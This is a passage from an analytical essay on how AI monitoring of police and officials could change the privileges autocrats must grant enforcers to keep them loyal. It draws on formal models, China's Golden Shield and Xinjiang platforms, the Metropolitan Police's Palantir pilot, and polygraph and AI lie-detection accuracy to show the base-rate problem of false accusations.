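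All of this assumes that the ruler can neither detect nor punish the diversion. AI monitoring would relax that assumption, but detection alone would not be enough. If the ruler only confiscates what he catches the agency stealing, and is equally likely to catch a large theft and a small one, the agency's best choice does not change, because every possible theft becomes less profitable by the same proportion and the agency still gains nothing by being honest.

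It needs something legitimate to lose. Suppose, to extend the model, that γ = 1 and the ruler's total outlay is 1. He pays the agency an amount w openly and gives it the remaining 1 − w for protection. If he catches it stealing, which happens with probability q, he takes everything, including the open pay. An honest agency keeps w if the regime survives, and the chance of that is α(1 − w). A dishonest one does best by leaving half of the outlay for protection and keeping the other half, but it also has to escape detection. Honesty is at least as good when

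w(1 − w) ≥ (1 − q)/4,

and the smallest payment that satisfies this is w = (1 − √q)/2. With a detection probability of 0.05, the ruler has to pay about 0.39 openly, and 0.61 goes on protection. At 0.5 he pays about 0.15, and 0.85 goes on protection. Without any detection only half the outlay did. (The extension and its figures are illustrative and not taken from the paper.) Privilege and detection work together here, as they do for the single policeman, and again the agency ends up with less as detection improves.

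The weakness of the extended model is its threat to take everything from an enforcer. Dragu and Gieczewski note that governments must keep relying on the same security forces even after corruption or failure has come to light, citing Russia's continued dependence on its army after it failed to defeat Ukraine quickly in 2022. Subordinates who fear severe punishment also hide bad news, so their reports stay positive until a crisis comes. AI monitoring might get around the false reports, but it would not give the ruler another army to rely on. The extended model is therefore more plausible for a regional police chief, whom the ruler can replace, than for the security service as a whole.

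In *Preventive Repression*, the ruler does worse when the agency can take bribes from the public, even though bribes don't come out of his own money, whereas in "politics" the agency takes a share of his gains. A likely reason is that an agency whose income comes from its influence over the ruler has to keep him in power to go on collecting it, while time spent extorting bribes from traders does little to stop a plot.

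The same reasoning suggests why the agency, too, is worse off when it can take bribes. It cannot credibly promise to resist them, so it neglects its work and the regime becomes more likely to fall, in which case the agency loses its position too. AI monitoring of bribes would therefore be useful to both the ruler and the agency. But the benefit might not be shared evenly within the agency. The formal model has a single security agent, while in a real police force the chief has the political influence and the constables take most of the small bribes. If monitoring stopped the bribes, the chief could demand more power in return, while the constables would just be poorer.

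### Why an enforcer would believe the promise

A policeman who stays honest to keep his flat has to trust the ruler not to take it anyway. Shapiro and Stiglitz describe a similar problem with performance bonds, deposits that a worker forfeits if the employer catches him shirking. The employer has a reason to accuse honest workers, and outsiders can't easily check how hard they worked. Pay that rises with seniority creates the same temptation, because the employer saves money by dismissing workers just before their best-paid years. Concern for his reputation restrains him only partly, since recruits often don't know why earlier workers had to leave.

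Late pensions, which looked cheap in the two-year example, are therefore the privilege most exposed to this temptation. AI monitoring could make it worse. A system that records everything officers do will catch almost all of them breaking some rule, and a ruler who alone controls the records can find a breach whenever a pension falls due. If someone independent could check the records, an honest officer would have a defence that workers in the older models lacked, but a ruler has little reason to allow such checks.

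Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers the problem from the ruler's side. A leader in his model needs captains to fight for him against challengers, who turn up at random at an average rate λ. Each battle costs a captain c, and the leader wins it with probability p. If captains discount future pay at a rate δ, the lowest income for which they will fight is

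y = c(δ + λ)/p.

As an illustration, suppose c is 10, δ is 0.1, and a challenger arrives every five years on average, so λ is 0.2. A captain then needs an income of 6 if he thinks his side has an even chance of winning, and about 3.3 if he thinks the chance is 90 percent.

Once the leader has won, he would like to keep the money he promised his captains. Myerson calls a leader absolute if a captain he cheats can withdraw his own help but nobody else will react. Such a leader deals with each captain separately, and the captains don't know how he treats the others. Even a captain who has always been paid must then worry that the leader has stopped paying some of the others, which would leave their side too weak to win the next battle. An absolute leader can therefore credibly recruit only limited support, and Myerson proves that he would always be better off if he could commit to a larger force.

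The remedy in the model is a court, a place where the main supporters meet and learn how the leader has treated each of them. If he cheats one, the others stop trusting him too, and he faces the next challenger alone. Because the court exposes him to this risk, his supporters can believe his promises to pay them.

AI monitoring that maps every officer's private contacts would make it harder for officers to plot, but it could also make them afraid to discuss a colleague who had lost his pension for no good reason. Like the absolute leader's captains, each officer would then have to guess how the ruler treats the others. Surveillance that raises the probability of detection could therefore make officers value the promised privileges less, and the ruler would have to offer more of them. This is an inference from the model, which concerns the supporters who put a leader in power. Ordinary constables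 never had a court where they could meet, although they do talk to each other at work.

*Credible power sharing and the longevity of authoritarian rule* describes a more practical arrangement. Legislatures and courts can't easily restrain a dictator who appoints their members, but he can hand control over posts and state privileges to a political party. People who serve the party for years can then be more confident of their reward, because the dictator no longer decides every case himself. A policeman, for example, may trust a housing committee more than he trusts the president. To gain that trust, the president has to give up some of his power to choose whom to reward, and monitoring doesn't reduce how much he must give up.

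### Surveillance and spending in China

The models predict that rulers with better surveillance will grant enforcers fewer privileges in return for loyalty. Direct evidence on enforcers' privileges is lacking, but there is evidence from China on the related choice between spending on the population and arresting its most determined dissidents. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that dictators often can't tell who would organise a protest and who merely grumbles. They therefore provide welfare for everyone, which satisfies the grumblers and isolates the organisers. If digital surveillance identifies the organisers, the police can arrest them, and the welfare becomes less necessary.

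Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance programme that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added networks of street cameras. Some of the country's roughly 3,000 counties completed each phase before others, so Xu could use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the early counties with the change in the rest over the same years.

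By the main estimate, counties that had the first phase by 2005 went on to spend 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. An alternative estimate, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, is 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. In counties with the new camera networks, police detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, compared with an average of 0.13 per county. Xu calls this almost a doubling, but it is closer to a three-quarters increase.

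When Xu estimated the budget categories together, security spending was about 29 million yuan higher per county with surveillance, while welfare spending was about 31 million lower and agricultural spending about 10 million lower. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly. The relative reductions were about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so a simple budget squeeze doesn't explain them well.

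The comparison is fairly persuasive, though the ministry did not choose the counties at random. Security spending and arrests had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, and the result for prisoners holds without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression was heaviest. However, the prisoner records come from human rights organisations and are incomplete. The gap in prisoners between the groups had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide, but the data cannot show which explanation is right.

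This evidence bears only indirectly on what it takes to keep an enforcer loyal. The Golden Shield monitored citizens rather than enforcers, and Xu measured co-optation through welfare open to everyone, whereas an enforcer's flat is valuable because others can't have it. The study supports the general idea that a government spends less on buying consent when it can identify troublemakers, but not the prediction that enforcers lose out, since the budgets of the agencies that employed them grew. The spending figures don't separate pay from equipment or extra staff, so individual officers may have gained little.

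Both results could hold at once. Surveillance of citizens produces more suspects for the police to follow and arrest, which increases the demand for enforcers. If the ruler also monitors the enforcers, he needs to give each of them less privilege to keep them honest. A ruler who did both might employ more policemen and treat each of them less generously. Slower welfare growth would help him do so, because it makes life after dismissal worse, which widens the privilege premium without any improvement to the flat.

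These savings may not last. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue from Chinese evidence that surveillance makes citizens more compliant at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and revise their view of the risks. Police officers can learn more easily than most citizens which breaches the system misses. If an officer initially believes a new system is effective but then sees it miss a few bribes, his estimate of q will fall, and a premium that kept him honest in the first year could be too small by the third.

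## What AI systems can see of an enforcer's conduct

The chance of catching a disloyal or dishonest enforcer depends on the traces his work leaves. A policeman who carries an official phone, logs in to a database and wears a camera produces a record of much of his working day. Police forces kept many of these records before AI, but in separate systems, and nobody had time to read most of them. AI helps mainly by connecting the records and reading the speech and text in them.

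### What each kind of record reveals

| Record | Shirking | Extortion | Defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or vehicle location | Absence from his post | Repeated stops at a shop where he has no case | Visits to opponents |
| Device and database logs | Long idle periods, copied files | Searches on people he has no case against | Searches on people who then flee |
| Rosters and overtime claims | Hours claimed but not worked, if another record contradicts them | Little | Many officers calling in sick at once |
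| Building access | Absence from the station | Little | Unexplained meetings at night |
| Expenses and bank records | False claims | Spending beyond his salary | Money moved abroad |
| Body-camera sound and picture | Whether he questioned anyone | A demand for money, if he makes it near the camera | Refusal of an order |
| Messages on official devices | Arrangements to cover for absent colleagues | Talk of payments | Warnings to opponents, plans with other officers |

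The most useful records are those an officer produces without meaning to, such as the log of his pass at a door. A roster is less reliable because it contains whatever somebody typed into it. IOPC's *Former Met detective would have been dismissed over false duty bookings* (2026), a notice from the watchdog that investigates serious police misconduct in England and Wales, describes a London detective sergeant who booked a colleague as on duty at least nine times when the man was abroad. The roster would have looked normal to anyone checking it, but WhatsApp messages proved that the sergeant knew where his colleague was.

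Extortion often leaves a trace before any money is paid, because a policeman who sells favours needs information, and each search he makes on a police database creates a log entry. The payment is harder to detect. Bank records help only if he deposits the money or spends it conspicuously, and he can register a car in his brother-in-law's name.

### Joining the records

Suppose the policeman who handed in twelve names worked under such a system. The software first has to establish that a payroll number, a phone and a door pass all belong to him. It then sorts the entries from each source by time. The roster shows him on duty from two until five. His phone was in the right street throughout, but at twenty past two he opened last year's list on his tablet, and his camera recorded café noise but no questions. A supervisor who saw only one of these entries would probably ignore it, but together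 they suggest that he copied the list.

A program can look for such contradictions by applying prewritten rules, such as flagging any officer whose phone is in another country while the roster lists him as on duty. It can also compare officers in similar jobs and flag unusual ones, such as a sergeant with three times the normal overtime. This can reveal schemes that nobody wrote a rule for. But it misses any practice that the whole station shares, so it would work worst in the most corrupt units, where an officer who refuses bribes stands out.

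Joining records also can't reveal what no system recorded. The log would record the deletions if the policeman typed thirty names into his tablet and later removed eighteen. But if he found thirty people and typed only twelve names, his records would look the same as those of an honest officer who had found twelve.

### Reading what no supervisor has time to read

Older monitoring software searched messages for keywords, which officers could avoid by using other words. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can work with meaning to some extent. Speech-recognition software first turns a recording into text, and the model receives that text with a description of what to look for, such as an officer offering to drop a matter in return for something. It can pick out "we can settle this between ourselves" even though the phrase contains no suspicious word. The system then gives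 an investigator the passage and its time in the recording, so he has to listen to two minutes of a shift instead of eight hours.

The American company Truleo already sells police forces software that transcribes body-camera recordings and classifies how officers speak to the public. Seattle's police stopped using it after their union objected.

The reading itself costs very little. Suppose that a force has 10,000 officers and records six hours of speech from each of them every day. People speak about 9,000 words an hour, which is roughly 12,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That makes 720 million tokens a day. At $2 per million tokens, the price at which OpenAI launched its model GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a model could read everything for $1,440, or about 14 cents an officer. Human listeners would need 60,000 hours, the working day of 7,500 people. (This calculation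 and the next are illustrative.)

Turning the speech into text can cost more than reading it. OpenAI's transcription service, Whisper, cost $0.006 a minute when it went on sale in 2023. At that price, transcribing the same recordings would cost $21,600 a day, fifteen times as much as reading them. Over 250 working days, transcription and reading together would cost about $576 an officer, before storage. A ruler who ran free transcription software on his own computers might pay much less. Either way, few governments would find the cost prohibitive, and they would run short of people to investigate what the software finds before they ran short of money.

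### The Metropolitan Police and Palantir

The best-documented case of AI monitoring of enforcers comes from a democracy. In 2026 London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) tested software from the American data company Palantir on its own workforce. The case shows what such software can find in records that an ordinary police force already holds. It can't show how a dictator would use the results, because the Met is scrutinised by courts, the press and an elected mayor.

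The project followed an undercover BBC documentary about the Met, after which its commissioner promised to use data to spot problematic behaviour. In *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, a letter to the deputy mayor, the Met's deputy commissioner admits that the force had tried several times to combine its separate staff records and failed (Jukes, 2026). It then hired Palantir. The contract's aims included combining data from "multiple standalone systems" and testing whether the tool could identify patterns and automate some of the analysis, according to the notice reproduced in UK Spending's *Unified Data Platform Phase 1* (2026). The contract price was £489,999. According to The Justice Gap's *Met using Palantir AI to root out corrupt officers* (2026), the mayor's office has to approve any police contract above £500,000, so this one did not need its approval.

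Feldman reported for the broadcaster LBC that the Met fed the software sickness records, overtime, expenses, building access and public complaints, and ran the week-long exercise without officers' knowledge. Police Professional's *Watched, not led* mentions other reported indicators, including access to unrelated files, changes in an officer's finances, and a high number of complaints, upheld or not. The Met's example of a useful combination is an officer who rarely comes to work and has declared a second job.

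In April the Metropolitan Police announced the results of a week of targeted checks. It was assessing 98 officers for misconduct or gross misconduct over abuse of the shift-rostering system for personal or financial gain, and had sent prevention notices to about 500 more. It was also assessing 42 senior officers for breaking the rules on working from home. Some of them had spent less than 40 percent of their working time in a Met building, although the policy for operational officers is at least 80 percent. Twelve officers were under investigation for not declaring that they were Freemasons, and another 30 had received notices on uncorroborated suspicion of the same thing. The Met had arrested two officers and suspended another two over the most serious allegations, which included fraud, sexual assault and abuse of authority for sexual purposes. It expected more arrests, and a trade magazine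 soon reported a third arrest.

If nobody appears in two categories, these figures add up to about 686 people, and some 640 of them, or 93 percent, were identified over rosters or attendance (the report's own arithmetic). Most of what the Met announced was therefore suspected shirking, and a prevention notice is not a finding of guilt. The figures don't show that shirking is more common in London than graver misconduct, because software can quickly compare rosters with door-pass records, whereas an officer who abuses a vulnerable woman may leave no trace in these systems until she complains.

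Some of the more serious cases came from phones. Jukes describes a check on a work phone in which AI analysis, combined with "EBACS data" (apparently building-access records), confirmed that inappropriate images involved a colleague, which exposed a relationship between the two. In another case the Met dismissed the head of its 1,200 volunteer officers. LBC's *Met's most senior special constable sacked* reports that he had received intimate images of a woman on his personal phone, photographed them with his work phone, sent the photographs back to himself and deleted them. Phone monitoring and Palantir's software still helped to identify them. The Met would probably have seen nothing if he had used a second personal phone instead of his work phone.

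The software also found 7,000 anomalies in the Met's systems which, in Jukes's words, "may indicate error or manipulation". He does not say how many turned out to be misconduct. For illustration, checking them all at two hours each would occupy eight investigators for about a year. At least one officer among the 500 who received notices says the Met warned him wrongly. Colbert and Osborne-Crowley (2026) report in *New fears over spread of Palantir’s influence* that he received his notice partly for cancelling a day's leave on his birthday, which he had done to sit a work exam. The roster contained the change, but apparently nobody had checked the reason.

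The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, objected strongly. Police Professional's *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home* (2026) quotes the federation's general secretary, who condemned "continuous 24/7 geo-location tracking" that could follow officers when off duty or at home. The federation feared that managers would use location data to question overtime or sick leave without asking for context, and it considered legal action over officers' right to a private life. It is unclear how far the software followed phones, since the Met's announcement did not mention location tracking and door records alone could have exposed the absent senior officers, but officers believed that it did follow them. One told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that he would keep a new work laptop in his garage, in a signal-blocking bag. That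 would protect his home life, but he would still have to use the laptop at work, since officers can face discipline for not logging in enough.

The force's own lawyers and data specialists had doubts too. UK organisations must assess the risks before processing sensitive personal data on this scale, and Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) examines the Met's assessment. The data covered more than 50,000 people and included health information and criminal offence data. In the assessment, the Met acknowledged that it was using data for purposes it had not originally specified and giving Palantir additional data to support a more "holistic" view. Its data protection officer questioned whether so much data was necessary and could not establish what would happen to it after the trial. According to the assessment, the system was still not ready for testing on 12 March, so the results announced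 in April came from a few weeks of use at most, on officers who had not yet had a chance to adapt.

The Met then proposed a much larger deal, paying Palantir about £25 million a year for two years, mainly to automate intelligence work and administration, but also to monitor staff. The mayor's office refused in May. One reason, according to the London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026), was that the Met had seriously considered only one supplier. Jukes disputed that the Met had acted improperly. Palantir later took the mayor's office to court. The Jewish Chronicle's *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* reports that, in the settlement, the office confirmed that the company's values had played no part in the decision.

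Despite this, in June the mayor's office let the Met continue the misconduct pilot for 12 months while it looked for a long-term supplier, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026). Stotles' *Culture, Standards & Integrity Ecosystem (CSIE) Capability* lists a contract for the same system at £1,959,996. If that covers the year and the same 50,000 people, it would come to about £39 a person. On 2 December the head of Palantir UK told a London Assembly committee that the Met was running an AI pilot on "integrity problems", according to Jaffer's *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (2026). This was probably the extended pilot.

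The obstacles in London were mostly legal and political, and a ruler without independent courts or a police union would face fewer of them. The technical work took a few months, after years of failed in-house attempts. A ruler whose police keep their records on paper, or falsify them from the start, would find it much harder to get the same result.

### Chinese officials and the Xinjiang platform

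China's government monitors its officials under formal rules, some of them published. Rules revised in 2017 require leading officials to declare their property, investments and foreign travel, and whether a spouse or child has moved abroad. The party checks a random 10 percent of the declarations each year. The declarations are relevant to defection as well as bribery, because they show which officials have wealth or family out of the ruler's reach. Under the Supervision Law of 2018, anti-corruption investigators can also examine bank accounts and, in major cases and with approval, use covert surveillance. This surveillance gives them access to private messages, which the Met's system reached only when the messages passed through a work device. The law provides for it in investigations of particular suspects, not as a routine check on everyone.

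The most ambitious system that journalists have described is Zero Trust, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed with the party's discipline inspectors. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that it could draw on more than 150 government databases. It mapped officials' relatives and associates, and looked for unusual bank deposits, new cars or government contracts in their names. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village road that an official had paid for existed. According to the newspaper, the system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012 in a trial covering 30 counties and cities, but some counties had already switched it off.

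Zero Trust targeted extortion and theft, and it included officials' families to address a weakness of ordinary bank checks. The figure of 8,721 officials caught is hard to interpret. It came from people involved in the project, nobody outside has verified it, and it does not show how many corrupt officials the system missed. Most of those caught kept their jobs with a warning or a minor punishment.

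Police supervisors in China can also inspect video of officers' enforcement work. Since 2016 the Ministry of Public Security has required officers to record specified kinds of enforcement, generally keep the recordings for at least six months, and leave the originals unedited. The rules predate language models that can read transcripts on this scale, but AI could now search the archive they created.

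Xinjiang offers the clearest view of software that manages enforcers as they repress people. The authorities there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data on residents, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims, and flags those it classes as suspicious. Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials use with the platform, had a security firm reverse engineer it, and published the findings in 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app mainly collects information on residents, but its code also contains functions for supervising the officials themselves.

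The platform sends an official a task, for example to visit a household that has used unusually large amounts of electricity. He has to question the people there, enter their explanation in a form and state whether the case needs further investigation. When he submits the form, the app logs his location and details that identify him. Supervisors can use the app to assign tasks and follow how officials perform them, and the app scores officials on their work. Human Rights Watch concluded that the app was partly meant to make sure officials carried out the government's repressive orders efficiently.

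Supervisors in Xinjiang can see on a screen when an official's visit is overdue, whereas a Stasi handler's idle files sat in a cabinet. The app checks that the visit took place and that the official filled in the form, but it can't verify the answers. An official who wants a good score can report suspicion as easily as innocence, so Soviet officers who worked through card indexes in 1937 would also have scored well. Human Rights Watch examined the program and official documents but not the scores, so it remains unknown how supervisors used the scores and whether officials worked harder because of them.

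### Reports about US federal employees

In April 2025 Reuters reported that appointees of Donald Trump had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's team, the Department of Government Efficiency, was using AI to monitor staff communications. The software was supposed to look for language hostile to Trump or Musk, including in Microsoft Teams.

The evidence is thin because Reuters relied on unnamed people describing what managers had heard, and it published no documents or output from such a system. An appointee who wanted to frighten staff could have said the same thing without having any such software. The EPA said it was looking at AI to improve administration but was not using it to make personnel decisions with Musk's team, which left open whether anyone was scanning messages. The report therefore establishes that some employees had reason to think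 they were being watched for disloyalty, but it does not establish that they were being watched.

The claim is technically plausible. An employer already holds the messages on its own systems, and a language model can sort them by attitude very cheaply. Most EPA staff are scientists and administrators, not enforcers, but a ruler could apply the same method to police officers' messages. It would find open criticism on official channels, but an officer planning to defect has good reason not to reveal it there, and one who grumbles about the leader may still follow orders.

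### Effort, mercy and intention

Even with all of these systems, a ruler would see little of how hard an enforcer tries. A language model can count the questions in an interrogation transcript and detect that the officer never asked about an obvious contradiction. But the transcript may not show whether he was lazy or thought the witness would say more the next day. Similarly, footage of a detective who searches thoroughly and fails to find a printing press looks much like footage of one who avoids the cupboard where it is hidden.

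Large-scale mercy by an official can be detected without AI. Leaked party documents that the New York Times published in 2019 describe Wang Yongzhi, the party chief of a county in Xinjiang, who built detention camps as ordered and then quietly released more than 7,000 inmates. The party removed and prosecuted him. Small acts of mercy are harder to detect. If an official visits one neighbour and writes that her electricity bill is high because of a new heater, the entry looks ordinary whether or not the heater exists. Software could flag officials who clear far more people than their colleagues, but an official who clears only one or two more than he should would stay within the normal range. So would an entire office that had become slightly more lenient.

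Intention is the hardest thing to observe, though some institutions have claimed to measure it. In 2022 a state research centre in Hefei, China, announced equipment that used facial expressions and brain waves to judge how party members responded to political education. The centre said the results could help strengthen their loyalty, then deleted the announcement after public criticism. Even if the equipment worked as described, it measured only a person's reaction to a lesson. An officer can pay full attention to a lecture on loyalty and believe it, but still refuse to fire on a crowd that includes his neighbours.

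## How many loyal enforcers would be wrongly accused

A ruler can't see an officer's intentions but can try to predict them from what the software records. Such predictions miss some traitors and flag some loyal officers. A system's false-positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags. The harm a given rate does depends on the base rate, which is how common the misconduct is among the people checked.

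### Rare treason and common corruption

Take a force of 100,000 in which 200 officers plan to defect. Suppose a system catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, which would be impressive for something people are trying to hide. It flags 180 of the 200, but also 4,990 of the 99,800 loyal officers. Only about 3.5 percent of the people on the list are guilty. (The calculations in this section are illustrative unless a named source made them.)

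At 40 hours a case, investigating all 5,170 flagged officers would occupy about 118 investigators for a year. A second test of the same quality would shorten the list to 162 plotters and about 250 loyal officers, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. That is unlikely. If one program flags an officer for visiting his brother in an opposition district, any other program that uses his contacts will probably flag him too.

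Checking more often would produce more false accusations against loyal officers. If the system ran every month and its errors were independent, 46 percent of loyal officers would be flagged at least once a year. If the errors were not independent, fewer loyal officers would be flagged, but the same ones would be flagged repeatedly.

Now suppose that 30,000 of the 100,000 extort money. The same system flags 27,000 of them and 3,500 honest officers, so about 88 percent of the officers it flags are guilty. But the ruler can't dismiss 27,000 people, more than a quarter of his police. If he can replace only 3,000 a year, an officer who takes bribes has a 10 percent chance of losing his flat, even though the software catches 90 percent of such officers. Ignoring false accusations for the moment, with a bribe of 100 and d = 0.9, the privilege premium needed to keep an officer honest is 111, compared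 with about 12 if the ruler could dismiss everyone he caught.

In a force where only 3,000 officers took bribes, the system would catch 2,700, and the ruler could replace them all. The same software could therefore keep an honest force honest but fail to clean up a corrupt one, where it would catch too many officers to replace. That may be why most of the officials whom China's Zero Trust system reportedly caught kept their jobs, though leniency or connections would also explain it. Treason presents a different problem, because it is rare and therefore hard to identify.

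### The polygraph study

Long before AI monitoring, the US Department of Energy screened staff for spies with the polygraph, which records signs such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, estimated the results of testing 10,000 employees if 10 of them were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning the test would rate a randomly chosen spy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times in ten.

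| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 |

On the sensitive setting, about one in 200 employees who fail is a spy. The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but most of the spies keep their jobs. When nearly everyone is innocent, high overall accuracy shows little about how well a test finds spies.

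Real tests would probably do worse, because the National Research Council assumed a higher accuracy than the evidence supported. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Someone being tested knows whether he took a file home yesterday, but may not be sure whether he ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person. A trained spy may also be able to control his physical reactions. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*.

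The review advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but no such follow-up existed for the polygraph. The review accepted that testing might deter some spies and prompt others to confess, because people believe the machine works. A former CIA officer who took about a dozen tests says in the Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that applicants who learned their charts showed an anomaly volunteered minor infractions they hadn't planned to mention.

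US agencies still use polygraphs, reportedly also to ask about personal loyalty. In *The FBI is using lie detectors to test employee loyalty*, Marcus cites a New York Times report that the FBI asked a senior employee during a polygraph test about negative remarks on its director, Kash Patel. Patel told the Senate in May 2026 that he doesn't order polygraph tests, but people familiar with recent tests told the newspaper that he did, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

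People who fail the test are more likely to be guilty when investigators already know that somebody in a small group is guilty. In August 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff over leaks to the press. If one of the 50 was the leaker and the test performed as on the sensitive setting above, about eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker would have an 80 percent chance of failing. About one in ten of those who failed would be guilty. That share is twenty times higher than in the search for spies, but failing the test would still be a poor basis for ending someone's career.

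### Lies, faces and voices

AI could change these results if it read guilt from a face or voice more accurately than a polygraph does from sweat and heartbeat. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) cites an accuracy of about 54 percent for people trying to do this, where guessing would give 50.

Lie-detection programs are often more accurate on material that resembles their training data. *Multimodal Behavioral Sensors for Lie Detection* (Grabowski, Łuczaj and Saeed, 2025) reports 74.4 percent accuracy for a program trained and tested on different video clips from a British comedy game show. *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 73 percent on the same collection and between 61 and 63 percent on two sets of laboratory recordings. When the *DecepGPT* program was trained on two of these collections and tested on the third, its average accuracy fell to about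 60 percent.

They also tested it on contestants from four countries who were pretending to have someone else's profession. A program trained in one country and tested in another was right 57.7 percent of the time on average. But two thirds of the clips contained lies, so a program that labeled every clip a lie would have been right 67 percent of the time.

*SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tested whether such programs work on unfamiliar recordings. The winning team used software to turn facial movements into written descriptions, then had a language model analyse the descriptions for signs of strain or suppressed emotion. Its system was right 71 percent of the time. The next two teams' systems were right about 57 percent of the time. Their low scores on a second measure, which falls when a program misses most cases of one kind, suggest that they gave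 nearly every clip the same verdict.

Even 71 percent accuracy would be too low to be useful for finding defectors. In a force of 100,000 with 200 plotters, a system that was right 71 percent of the time about both loyal and disloyal officers would flag 142 of the plotters, but it would also wrongly flag about 28,900 loyal officers.

Researchers disagree about whether better models would help. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes 12 studies in which a Google model judged whether people were telling the truth. The studies used more than 19,000 simulated AI judges, according to Michigan State University (2025). The model's best result was 57.7 percent, on statements about friends. It was a small model from 2024, so this is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. But Markowitz also argues that there are no reliable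 outward signs of lying. If he is right, a more capable model would have nothing to detect.

The evidence on whether lies can be detected is mixed. *Leveraging natural language processing, machine learning, and a knowledge-grounded language model*, a 2026 paper on lies in written language, cites earlier findings that the verbal signs of lying carry over inconsistently from one dataset to another. *MuDD* (2026), which introduces a new set of recordings, shows that liars' faces differ markedly from person to person, but that the skin's electrical response fluctuates more during a lie than during the truthful answers around it. That response may be a usable signal, and a ruler could order his police to wear the skin sensors needed to read it. But these sensors measure sweating, as the polygraph already does, and loyal officers also sweat when they are afraid.

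Measuring a pulse from a distance is also unreliable. In a second competition that Zhu and colleagues organised, programs estimated heart rate from tiny colour changes in video of a face. The best program was off by about 3 beats a minute on average when the test videos resembled its training data. The same team's error rose to almost 18 on videos of drivers, which did not resemble that data.

Programs are much better at detecting some physical states. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a review of medical uses of facial analysis, describes two laboratory experiments in which software told real pain from faked pain with 85 and 88 percent accuracy, compared with 55 and 49 percent for human observers. But the researchers knew who was in pain because they had caused it with cold, and nobody can produce disloyalty on demand in the same way to train a program.

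The US Defense Department has worked on such tools since 2019. According to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026), one slide listed a goal of interpreting an interviewee's feelings with 75 percent accuracy, and an official said in July that the models were trained mainly on data from laboratory volunteers. After reporters asked about scientists' criticisms, the department's vetting agency said its current project did not use large language models or analyze faces or voices. It did not say whether it still used other AI models to detect deceptive language. The agency has also funded research on a credibility score based on eye movements, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*.

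### The loyalty score in Hefei

The Chinese centre in Hefei that announced loyalty-testing equipment in 2022 published very little to support its claim. According to a deleted post, which Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party* translated, the equipment measures skin conductivity as well as faces and brain waves, and is meant to establish levels of "concentration, recognition and mastery" of political education. In the accompanying video, a researcher sat at a screen, took a test and received a score.

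Pollard, in *China Taps AI to Gauge ‘Loyalty’ of Party Members*, cites a report in The Times that the centre had monitored 43 party members, all from its own research team. Sankaran (2022), in *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people’s loyalty*, found no peer-reviewed study supporting the claim.

To show that the score measured loyalty, the centre would have needed to compare it with whether people later did something disloyal. It tested 43 of its own researchers, and there may not have been a disloyal person among them. If there wasn't, the centre could not estimate how many disloyal people the equipment would miss.

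### What false accusations do to the price of loyalty

So far, the loyal officers on the list have only added to investigators' work. If the ruler dismisses some of them, he also changes how much loyalty he gains by granting privileges. In the earlier formula, an honest officer was sure to keep his flat. Suppose now that he loses it with probability f each year despite doing nothing wrong, and that an officer who takes a bribe loses it with probability q, whether for the bribe or for another reason.

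If the honest officer is still in his post next year, it is then worth v/(1 − d(1 − f)) to him, because each later year's premium v reaches him only if no false accusation has cost him the flat by then. Taking a bribe g raises his chance of losing the post from f to q. The bribe therefore costs him (q − f) times that value, discounted by a year, and he stays honest if

v ≥ g(1 − d(1 − f))/(d(q − f)).

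With q = 0.5, d = 0.9 and g = 100, the premium rises like this:

| Yearly chance of wrongful dismissal, f | Premium needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 206 |
| 0.4 | 511 |

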